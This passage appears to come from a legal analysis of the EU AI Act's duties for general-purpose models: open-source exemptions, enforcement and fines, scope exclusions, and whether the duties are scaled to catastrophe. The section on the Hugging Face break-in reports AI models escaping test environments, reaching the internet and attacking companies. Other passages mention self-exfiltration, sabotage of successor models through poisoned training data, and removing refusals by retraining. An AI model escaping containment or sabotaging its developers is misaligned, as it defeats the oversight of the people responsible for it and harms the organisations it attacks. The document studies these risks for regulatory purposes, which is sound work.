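The relief for open-source models depends on how a provider releases its model, not on the company's size. Article 53(2) exempts providers from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, its architecture and information on its use. Another article exempts such providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there. The European Commission states in its *General FAQ* that neither exemption covers models with systemic risk.

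| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open model without systemic risk | Any systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy on copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
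| Evaluating and reducing systemic risks, reporting incidents, protecting the model | No | No | Yes |

The European Commission's guidelines give two reasons for the exemption, both from recital 102. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and a model is already fairly transparent when its parameters and architecture are published. But published parameters don't reveal which books or websites the developer used, so the exemption doesn't cover the duties on copyright and training content.

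The Omnibus left one awkward duty in place for open models. Under Article 25, a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help it will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. So if the software company builds its screening tool on an open language model, the model's developer seems to need a written agreement with a company it may never have heard of.

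### What counts as open source

Many companies call a model open when anyone can download it. The European Commission's guidelines require more.

| Condition | Compatible with the exemption | Incompatible |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Users must credit the developer or share modified versions on the same terms | Research use only; no redistribution; an extra licence above a certain number of users |
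| Payment | Optional paid support or a premium version | A fee for commercial use; compulsory support contracts; access only through a website with paid advertisements |
| Personal data | Collection strictly for the model's security | Collection for any other purpose as a condition of access |
| Publication | Parameters, architecture and usable information about the model's abilities and limits | Parameters alone |

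The conditions on payment don't affect transactions between microenterprises.

Most of these conditions protect users' freedom and competition, and they can lead to different duties for the providers of equally dangerous models. Suppose two companies publish identical models, one for any use and the other for research only. A criminal could run either model on their own computer, but only the first company is exempt from the documentation duties.

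Under the guidelines, a licence may still ban uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and does not unfairly single out certain users. A provider may also verify who downloads the model. But the licence must let every user pass the files on, so verification mainly slows the first downloads. A licence ban on making weapons will not deter someone who is willing to break the criminal law.

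### An open model just below the threshold

Suppose a company outside the EU publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, under a licence that meets all the conditions. Unless the model matches the most advanced ones or the Commission designates it, the company needs only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and has no duty to test whether the model helps people make weapons.

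This gap comes mainly from the compute threshold, which exempts the model from the duties that address systemic risk. If the company kept the model closed, it would have to write more documentation but still wouldn't have to reduce any systemic risk. The open-source exemption does, however, remove some of the information that might show the AI Office that the threshold had missed a systemic risk.

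The technical documentation could matter because it includes evaluation results and the computing resources used for training. Anyone can count a published model's parameters, but estimating its training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which need not be in the published files. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens and an outsider assumes 10 trillion, they will underestimate the compute by a third. The AI Office can download the model and test its abilities without the provider's help, which is an advantage over a closed model, but its small evaluation unit would need a reason to choose this model over hundreds of others.

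The exemption is proportionate insofar as it spares a provider from duplicating public information, but it goes too far where the information is not public. The Act could keep most of the relief and still require the provider to report its estimated training compute and its results on any tests of dangerous abilities. A provider that already has this information could send it in an afternoon.

### A release that nobody can recall

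The provider of an open model above the threshold has the same duties as a closed competitor, but some are harder to fulfil. Under the Code, a provider that finds a risk unacceptable may have to withdraw or recall its model. It can remove the files from its own website, but it can't delete copies from other people's computers. It also can't monitor what those people ask the model, or install a filter after discovering a new danger.

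The Code accounts for this by requiring safeguards that withstand retraining and suit the method of release. A provider therefore can't justify publishing a model by citing refusals that a user could remove by retraining it.

Doing so may be cheap. Training the 405-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 1,400 chip-hours. At €2 per hour, that costs about €2,700, compared with €43 million for the original training run.

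In the invented systemic risk tiers for biology, Tier 2 begins at 10 points and requires the company to use filters and account monitoring. Neither works once users run the model on their own machines, so under this framework the company could openly publish only a Tier 1 model.

An open provider would also need a wider safety margin. Suppose that better tools raise the model's score by one point every six months. A closed provider can release the model at just under 9 points, test it again after six months and add filters when it reaches Tier 2. An open provider has to plan for the years in which its files will circulate. Over three years the score would rise by six points, so a provider planning that far ahead could publish only a model that starts below 4, and lower still to allow for errors in the test.

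Proportionality here is precautionary, and releasing a model openly doesn't lighten the duties tied to its danger. If anything, the Code, read carefully, makes open release harder to justify than closed release of an equally capable model. But each company writes its own tiers, so another company could require only refusal training up to 30 points and publish the same model. Under the Code, it would have to explain why that was acceptable. The AI Office could disagree, but probably only after people had downloaded the files, since the release doesn't need its approval in advance.

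### The effect on other companies' security

An open release also changes what the Code requires of other companies, because Commitment 6 exempts a model from the security measures if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of one that anyone can download. The exemption applies even if the downloadable model doesn't meet the open-source conditions or its provider hasn't signed the Code.

The Code doesn't define "inferior". Suppose a closed model scores below an open one on mathematics, law and programming, but above it on virology. A company that compares average scores would claim the exemption, although terrorists would have a reason to steal the closed model. The Code's instruction to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, assessing and mitigating systemic risk, suggests a stricter reading, in which the open model has to be better at everything relevant to the risks in question.

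Security measures also address dangers other than theft. Commitment 6 includes checking the training data for signs of tampering, isolating the model so that it can't copy itself out, and guarding against sabotage by insiders. The Code requires none of these for an exempt model. If an attacker secretly altered a chatbot with 300 million users so that it gave false medical advice, those users could still be harmed even if a better model was available for download. The exemption suits the danger of theft well, but its wording is so broad that it also removes protections against these other dangers.

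A provider that relies on the exemption may still breach Article 55, because its duty of adequate cybersecurity has no such exemption and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. That duty could require very little for a model that nobody would want to steal, but it presumably requires some protection for one that millions of people rely on.

### What openness is worth

A rule based only on danger would not account for the benefits of openness. A university can test an open model without asking permission, repeat another group's experiment on the same version, and publish the results at once. The provider of a closed model chooses its evaluators and can usually delay publication by up to 30 business days. Open models also help competition, because a software company can run one on its own computers instead of depending on a supplier that might raise prices.

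The argument from scrutiny is weaker for dangerous abilities than for ordinary software. Users of an open-source web browser want the repaired version when researchers find a security hole, but someone who wants a pathogen will keep the old version of a model that can help make one. Researchers can warn society about the model and help improve the next one, but they can't repair the copies already in circulation.

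How much an open release increases the danger depends on what is already available. If the best open model trails the best closed one by six months, publishing a model that matches the closed one gives attackers the new ability six months early. If another developer is about to publish a similar model next week, holding back achieves much less. But every developer can make that argument about the others, and if they all act on it, the least cautious developer determines how fast the ability spreads.

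In its list of possible safeguards, the Code suggests a compromise in which the provider doesn't publish the parameters at first. A provider could offer the model through its own servers for six months, let outside researchers test it, and publish the parameters only if nothing alarming turned up. Competitors and researchers would get the open model six months later, but the provider could still withdraw it while people were learning what it could do.

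## Supervision, fines and what lies outside the Act's reach

In the first year that the model duties applied, the Commission could not penalise a provider that ignored them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model, require safeguards, take the model off the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### From questions to a recall

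Suppose the AI Office doubts that the maker of the 405-billion-parameter model tested it properly for biological risks. It can begin with an informal "structured dialogue". If that doesn't settle the matter, the Commission can formally request the company's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for wrong or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

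The next step is to test the model, and the European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance, but only if the documents were insufficient. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate its risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without having to show that the documents were insufficient. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has consulted on draft rules for choosing those experts and running the evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

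Finally, the Commission can request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives;
- safeguards against a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

Although this is called a "request", the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. During the dialogue, the provider can offer commitments, such as limiting detailed biology help to vetted researchers, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

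The first item on the list omits Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risk. If the company skipped its biology tests altogether, the Commission could fine it for breaching Article 55. But the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model itself before it could require particular safeguards. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before a recall, only that the recall be "necessary and appropriate". A court would presumably still ask why a lighter measure wasn't enough.

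### How large the fines can be

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a provider for withholding information or refusing access to the model, even if the model turns out to be safe.

Article 99 covers breaches of the rules on AI systems. *EU AI Act Enforcement* lists its maximum fines, which reach 7% of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices. Large companies again face the higher figure, while SMEs face the lower one. *Chapter XII*, a reproduction of the Act's penalty rules, shows that this relief covers only "each fine referred to in this Article". Article 101 has no lower cap for small firms in the consolidated text of July 2026.

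| Breach | Ceiling | Large company, €10 billion turnover | SME, €20 million turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | 7% or €35 million | €700 million | €1.4 million |
| Duties for high-risk systems | 3% or €15 million | €300 million | €600,000 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million | €300 million | €15 million |

The large company can be fined more than twice as much for a prohibited practice as for a breach of the model duties. But the SME's maximum fine for breaching the model duties is three quarters of its annual turnover, more than ten times its maximum for the prohibited practice of selling software that infers employees' emotions. The same €15 million ceiling applies to ordinary general-purpose models, so a small company could face it for failing to publish a summary of its training data.

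Small mid-caps get only part of the relief, because the lower cap for their size class doesn't cover prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum fine of €3 million for breaching the high-risk duties but €35 million for a prohibited practice.

The Commission can set a fine below the ceiling. It must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and take account of proportionality, so a €15 million fine for a late summary would be hard to defend. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under the Code. Before imposing a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Court's scrutiny is much closer than the lenient test in *Fedesa* and Amazon's case, and it gives a small provider real protection.

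There is also a case for the flat amount. The 50-person company with €400 million in capital has annual sales of €3 million. If the SME rule applied, its maximum fine would be €90,000, about 0.2% of the cost of its training run. A €15 million fine would be five times its sales but less than 4% of its capital. The same fine could bankrupt a company that has little money beyond its €20 million in sales. A ceiling linked to training cost or total assets, unlike one linked to turnover, would distinguish between these two companies.

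The ceiling on fines may be too low to deter very large companies. With the earlier example's €50 million saving and one-in-ten chance of being caught, only a fine above €500 million deters, but the ceiling for the company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million. A fine of that size deters only if the AI Office catches more than one offender in six. Losing access to the market is probably the stronger threat. If the EU brings in a tenth of that company's sales, withdrawing all its models for a year would cost it €1 billion in revenue.

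### The first four months

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

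Mätzler reports that the Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The whistleblower channel could be the most useful, since customers can't see what a developer does with a model before release.

Staff are scarce. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July, about one for each company that received a request. They can bring in outside experts, and Virkkunen announced a call to expand the EU's evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*. That capacity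 should be operational by 2027.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. According to Stan, one was Sol, OpenAI's flagship model. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

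OpenAI and Anthropic first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. In early December 2026, the investigations had not opened, and the Commission had not announced a fine against either company.

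An earlier incident may give the Commission a simpler case. In May, OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required. If a report was due, at least one of the Act's duties must already apply to accidents during testing, but lawyers disagree about whether any of them do.

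The timing could also make it difficult to fine any breaches in May and July, because the duties already applied then but the Commission's power to fine began only in August. A false or incomplete answer to the October requests would not raise that problem, because it would be a new breach.

### What Article 2 excludes

The Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models or AI systems on the EU market, or who put AI systems into service in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 2 excludes several activities, three of which matter most here.

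The first exclusion covers AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It applies to private contractors as well as armies, and it reflects the rule in the EU treaties that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act applies when a police force starts using a military image-recognition system for ordinary crime. The exclusion covers systems but not models, so a developer that sells the same language model to a defence ministry and to banks keeps all its duties for the model. But a weapon-targeting system built on that model falls outside the Act, regardless of how many people an error could kill.

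Scientific research is also excluded, but only if the system or model is "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose" of research and development. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), this arguably covers only models that a provider trains and uses internally, solely for that purpose. A university's model for studying how neural networks learn would qualify, but a commercial model would not qualify just because some of its customers are scientists.

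Finally, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development "prior to" a model's being placed on the market or put into service. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have called this exclusion into question. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate, temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A model that escapes from a simulation and hacks a real company fits that definition poorly.

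### Do the duties reach a model still in testing?

The European Commission told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. In its guidelines, it bases this on the recitals, under which providers are expected to assess risks continuously and act throughout the model's lifecycle. It wants the more thorough assessments done at regular intervals and before key decisions.

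The binding articles give this position some support. Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from a model's development as well as from its release or use. Article 52 can require a provider to notify the Commission before training starts, which suggests that the Act has some bearing on models at that stage.

The case against applying the Office's powers to unreleased models also rests on the Act's articles. Article 2(8) explicitly excludes testing before release, the definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research or prototyping, and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. Recitals can't override these provisions. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that applying the Office's powers to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". Lawyers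 made a similar objection when news of the October requests came out.

One reading gives effect to both sets of provisions. Once a company places a model on the market, its duties would cover the whole of that model's development, so the AI Office could examine how the company contained the model during tests a year earlier. If the company never released the model, it would not be a provider of that model and would have no duties for it. This seems the most natural way to fit the articles together, but it is awkward that a company that released a model after a serious accident in testing would be answerable under the Act, while one that abandoned the model might not be. The AI Office might also have to wait for a release before it could act with any legal certainty.

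Part of the Hugging Face case may be easier than this. If Sol was already on sale in the EU when it escaped, the testing exclusion can't cover it, because that exclusion ends when a model reaches the market. OpenAI couldn't get around this by arguing that it had trained Sol further since its release, because the Commission's guidelines treat all later development by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. Only the second model would then raise the harder question.

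OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, and several of its commitments, such as tests during training and protection against a model's escape, apply before release. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies have kept these commitments. That would avoid some argument about what good practice requires, but not about whether the Act applies to a model in testing, which only the Court of Justice can settle. If it doesn't, a signatory that neglected the Code at that stage has broken a promise but not the law.

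### Models that never leave the company

A developer can also finish testing a model and then use it only on its own premises. The guidelines treat such a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU.

Suppose a developer keeps its best model in-house. If the company uses the model to screen applicants for its Paris office, the model is covered because that use affects people's rights. If the model writes and repairs the code behind the company's public chatbot, it is probably covered too, although the company could argue that the process is not "essential" because its engineers would manage without the model. If the model is used only to look for better ways to train its successor, the company can rely on the research exclusion.

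That last use may not be the safest. At a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October 2026, the scientific panel also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. A model doing such work might have access to the company's computing power and other models' weights, and no customer would be there to notice a problem.

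*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* offers the Commission a somewhat broader basis for applying the Act. It argues that the Act covers a model once the company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, even internally. The research exclusion is worded strictly, so one regular commercial task might bring a model under the Act even if it otherwise does only research. But the Act still requires a link to the EU. A laboratory in California that uses a model only there, for work that affects no European product or person, seems to fall outside it on any of these readings.

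Even if the Commission wins the argument about scope, its strongest power, withdrawing a model from the market, is of little use against an unreleased model. It would have to require safeguards instead, such as Pandit's example of cutting a model's internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. Pandit also points out that a company can respond to an order by shutting down that model and continuing with a different one, so an order about a single model may do less to prevent the next escape than an order about how the company runs its tests.

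## Whether the duties are scaled to catastrophe or to other concerns

The claim that the systemic-risk rules are scaled to catastrophe needs three premises:

1. The trigger picks out models that could cause harm on a mass scale.
2. The duties aim to prevent that kind of harm.
3. The duties grow as the possible harm grows.

All three have to be true. Suppose a law requires 20 lifeboats on every ship longer than 150 metres. The law aims to prevent drowning, and longer ships often carry more people. But a cargo ship with a crew of 25 would need as many lifeboats as a liner with 3,000 passengers, so the law would not be scaled to the number of people who could drown.

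The five-part yardstick for catastrophe can test these premises. Its question about triggers tests whether the Act covers the right models. Its questions about stopping a release and acting before harm test what the duties are aimed at, and those about growth, checks and penalties test whether the duties are scaled to the danger.

### The trigger

Training compute is a better indicator of a model's capability than of its danger. CSET names GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as models above the 10^25 threshold. Newer models have since surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but Article 55 sets the same four duties for it as for the most advanced model.

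The threshold also misses some capable models. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives the example of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's account, R1 would not meet the compute threshold, yet it could match some of the most advanced models of its time. The Commission could still designate R1, but it would have to decide that the protein model ESM3 is general-purpose before designating it.

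The Act's other criteria, including the number of users and the condition about the EU market, have even less to do with catastrophe. Suppose a flaw in a pricing assistant leads 200,000 small firms to undercharge by €5,000 each. The total loss of €1 billion is arguably a significant impact on the market, but it involves no deaths.

In the Code, Samwald and colleagues give the same overarching objective as Article 1 of the Act, starting with the functioning of the internal market. A market aim is compatible with a concern about catastrophe, since EU toy-safety law also has a market basis and exists to protect children. But a provider can't infer from a market aim that preventing mass death matters more than preventing lost sales.

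The trigger is therefore loosely related to the danger of catastrophe. That would be good enough for deciding which models officials should look at first, but the Act also uses the trigger to decide which companies must look for systemic risks at all.

### Which risks became mandatory

The best evidence that the duties are aimed at mass harm is the Code's list of risks, which changed during drafting. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, open for comment until 15 January 2025) listed five risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The drafters had in mind models used in widely used, high-stakes decision systems and models that pass a discriminatory pattern on to many products.

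The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) removed discrimination from the mandatory list.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory risks | Cyber offence; weapons; manipulation; loss of human oversight; discrimination | Cyber offence; weapons; manipulation; loss of control | The same four as in the third draft |
| Discrimination | Mandatory | For "potential consideration" | An example companies must draw on when they list possible risks |
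| Risk tiers | For every systemic risk the company identifies | Required only for the four mandatory risks | For every systemic risk the company identifies, with an exception where tiers don't suit a risk outside the four |
| An "unacceptable" tier | Required | Required for the four | Not required; one tier must be higher than the model has reached |

The drafters gave two reasons for the shorter list. They wanted it to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as the Act's definition requires. They also thought that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that other laws or the Act's own chapters on AI systems dealt with them better.

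The final Code partly restored the duty to consider discrimination, which the third draft had weakened to "as appropriate". A company must now list possible risks of five types, including risks to fundamental rights. The drafters also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. A company must describe in its Model Report how it identified its risks, so if it drops discrimination, officials can see why.

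Hacker and colleagues are still unsure whether companies and the AI Office will consider discrimination in practice, because the Code clearly focuses on the four mandatory risks. They report that the negotiators disagreed over whether systemic risk should mean mainly extreme dangers or should give equal weight to harms already affecting vulnerable people. Covering these existing harms would have made providers' costs harder to predict.

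Three of the four mandatory risks could plausibly lead to mass death. The fourth, manipulation, is a mixed case because the Code connects it with democratic processes and the exploitation of people for protected characteristics such as ethnicity. The chapter is also the main source for the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. The framework is a sample policy for a developer concerned with "potential catastrophic risks", though METR doesn't necessarily consider it ideal.

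The timing of the Code's duties also fits the aim of preventing catastrophe. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that companies must go through the risk process before major decisions, such as a large training run or a release, and the Code bars them from proceeding if the risk is unacceptable. But a company that hasn't signed the Code is bound only by Article 55, which covers systemic risks of every kind and has no explicit rule about release. The duties are therefore mainly about catastrophe in the Code, but much less clearly so in the Act.

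### Speed, cascades and irreversibility

One would expect a law about catastrophe to give special weight to harms that happen too fast to stop, set off further harms or can't be undone. The Code has included all three since its second draft, but their status has changed.

The third draft of the Code listed speed, cascading harm and irreversibility among six considerations, alongside specificity to advanced capabilities and "significant impact". The drafters explained significant impact as large-scale negative effects and didn't mention the market. In the final Code, Samwald and colleagues split the list into "essential" and "contributing" characteristics. The essential ones are the three conditions in the Act's definition, including a significant impact on the EU market. Speed, cascading harm and irreversibility are only contributing.

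Suppose a new model creates two risks, both specific to its advanced capabilities and both able to spread through products built on it. One is a pricing flaw that costs small firms €1 billion, which they could recover in court. The other is that someone uses the model to design an organism that wipes out a wild species with little commercial value. The extinction would be irreversible and could set off further harm in the ecosystem, but only the pricing flaw clearly meets the Act's condition that a systemic risk have a significant impact on the EU market.

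Hacker and colleagues would rank these features differently. Two of their four criteria for systemic risk are possible irreversibility and complexity that lets harm cascade. The other two are the scale of the damage and harm to society that exceeds the sum of individual harms.

The Code could hardly have been written differently, because a voluntary code can't change a definition in the Act. The ranking also doesn't affect whether a company assesses the four mandatory risks. It matters more that the Code gives irreversibility no definite role once a company has identified a risk. It doesn't explicitly require a wider safety margin for irreversible harm, though a company could reasonably decide that one is appropriate.

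### Whether the duties grow

The Act divides models into only two tiers, ordinary and systemic-risk. The second draft of the Code assumed that there would be only a few systemic-risk models. It said that if there turned out to be many, a later draft might need more detailed tiers of commitments, focused on the models with the largest or most severe risks. The number of models above the threshold has grown since then, but the Code still has one set of commitments for all of them, apart from the reliefs for small firms and for models no more dangerous than an earlier one.

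Within each company, a model that reaches a higher tier needs stronger safeguards. But the drafters removed two requirements that would have tied the tiers more firmly to harm. One required companies to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale". The drafters dropped it in the third draft because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define tiers differently.

The third draft also described an unacceptable tier and gave two examples of models that might fall into it. The example for cyber offence was a model that could fully automate attacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, for no more than human experts would cost. A company would need a very high level of security before its model reached that tier, and the drafters noted that such security didn't yet exist. The example for loss of control was a model that sabotaged the development of later models, for instance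 by poisoning their training data.

In the invented biology example, the company would have had to state in advance which score it considered unacceptable, at least without further safeguards. The final Code instead requires a Tier 3 that the model hasn't reached and an explanation of how the company decides what is acceptable. The loss is limited because a company still may not proceed when it finds the risk unacceptable, but the AI Office no longer receives a tier labelled "unacceptable" that it could hold the company to.

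Checks and penalties increase even less with risk. Even in the highest tier, a provider can release a model without the AI Office's approval. The maximum fine is the same for failing to provide a summary of training data as for releasing a model that helps people make pathogens, although the Commission must consider how serious the breach was when it sets the amount.

This makes the premise about growth the weakest of the three. The drafters adopted it as a principle, writing in both drafts that commitments should be stricter for higher risk tiers and for "uncertain risks of severe harm". But in the final Code, each company mostly decides how much stricter its commitments become.

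### Too heavy for a speculative danger

Companies can accept that a catastrophe would be terrible and still object that the Code's duties take staff away from more useful work. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, makes this argument against provisions it considers overly complex, inflexible or beyond the Act, saying they would use up "finite risk management resources" without clearly adding value. For example, if a company has ten safety specialists and six of them write loss-of-control scenarios, only four are left to fix the ways people already get round the model's safeguards.

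Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments on the third draft, objects to defining risks outside "an established scientific consensus". Hugging Face wanted developers to share more evaluation results so that others could check the evidence. The governments of France, Germany and Italy made a related argument in 2023, that the danger came from the uses of AI rather than from the technology.

Events have weakened the claim that the danger is speculative, but more for some risks than for others. In June 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the stability of the EU's financial system, issued a formal warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). A month later, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. These events make cyber offence, and the failure to contain a model, hard to dismiss as speculation.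 They are poor evidence about biological weapons, where the case for danger still rests mostly on tests and expert judgment. Under the precautionary principle, that uncertainty doesn't justify inaction, but authorities must keep their measures proportionate and review them.

This reply doesn't answer the objection about scarce staff, because a real danger doesn't make every form useful. Some people who take catastrophe seriously also want a narrower law. Campos, founder of the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, reports in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that chairs of the drafting process publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would substantially reduce the number of models the AI Office has to deal with.

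### Too light for the stakes

The opposite complaint concerns what the rules leave out. A company needs no licence to train or release a frontier model, whereas a drug company needs approval before it can sell a medicine. The rules also set no fixed limit on how much risk a company may accept.

Campos describes an estimate the Code could produce: if a company tolerates a certain level of capability, there is a 1% to 10% chance that someone will misuse the model to kill more than 1,000 people, which means at least 10 to 100 expected deaths. A company that wrote this in its Model Report could still call the risk acceptable if it could justify the decision. The AI Office could not reject it by pointing to a numerical limit in the Code, whereas a licensing authority with a fixed limit could easily refuse.

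The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, judged that the third draft of the Code largely drew on what companies were already doing or had promised to do. It saw real value in turning those practices into a shared standard, but thought the Code would for now be more "a useful compliance tool" than a way to raise safety standards robustly.

Campos agrees that the rules on acceptable risk mostly generalise existing practice, but considers the Code a major success. Companies used to choose which risks to cover, and now all signatories must cover the same four. Anthropic's policy at the time let it rely on temporary safeguards if its long-term ones weren't ready, but Campos reads the Code as requiring the company to stop instead. Governments would also see risk estimates that companies had withheld for fear of bad publicity.

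A licence's value would depend on the competence of the people who granted it, and an evaluation unit of around 40 people would struggle to approve every frontier model promptly. Nobody can yet reliably measure the probability that a numerical limit would cap. These are good reasons for caution about a full licensing system now, but they don't rule out requiring the AI Office's approval for a few models that reach a very high tier. Campos and the Ada Lovelace Institute both put some hope in updates to the Code or its standards. How much those updates help will depend largely on whether the AI Office keeps raising what it accepts as state of the art.

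### Harms that are already happening

Fundamental-rights groups argue that the focus on catastrophe has pushed present harms out of the Code. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which took part in the drafting, wrote that the third draft would "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that models already reproduce gender stereotypes and racism, reveal personal data and help people make sexual images of others without their consent.

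Their legal argument is strong. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, and the related recital mentions discrimination. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues trace that recital almost entirely to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code that requires AI developers to reduce harmful bias. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) adds that the serious incidents providers must report include breaches of fundamental-rights law. It would be odd to require a company to report such a breach but not to carry out the assessment that might have prevented it.

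The drafters answered that discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models. The Center for Democracy & Technology, however, cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that finding holds for frontier models, discrimination meets the same test as weapons, because the harm rises with capability.

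The drafters also relied on other laws, and the Center for Democracy & Technology explains what each of them leaves out:

- The Act's risk-management duty for high-risk systems covers only risks that the system's provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or better information. A screening company can't redesign a language model that it bought from someone else.
- The duty to check data for bias is of little help if the bias comes from the model's original training data and another company holds that data.
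- The Digital Services Act's risk duties apply to very large platforms and search engines, and many model developers operate neither.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to large "gatekeeper" companies and doesn't require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

Suppose 40 screening tools use the same language model, each screening 250,000 applicants a year, and a bias in the model causes an extra 0.5% of applicants to be wrongly rejected. That is 1,250 extra wrongful rejections a year per tool, which each provider may attribute to chance, and 50,000 across all 40 tools. The model's developer is in the best position to find the common cause and fix it once for all the tools.

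The Omnibus has since weakened the drafters' answer by delaying the duties for hiring tools until December 2027. Equality and data-protection law apply in the meantime, but an applicant usually can't tell that a model caused the rejection.

A fair objection to testing the model for bias is that whether a hiring decision is discriminatory depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's instructions, none of which the model's developer knows. But neither company can see the whole problem, which is a reason to test at both levels. A joint letter from civil-society groups, published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), warns that the gap could also outlast the Code, because a future technical standard might be based on it.

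It is less clear that concern about catastrophe caused the change. A company can test for both bias and weapons knowledge, and a bias test is often cheap. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blame corporate pressure for the change, and describe a workshop at which a participant stressed the need to reduce requirements so that Europe wouldn't miss out on innovation. If they are right, the rights groups lost to the same argument that companies make against the catastrophe duties, which is that the requirements are too burdensome.

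### One definition for several aims

Legal scholars such as Hacker and colleagues see the underlying problem as a single definition serving aims that need different measurements. Assessing whether a model helps with weapons requires testing what it can teach an amateur. Assessing discrimination requires comparing results between groups of people. Market effects depend on how many companies use the model.

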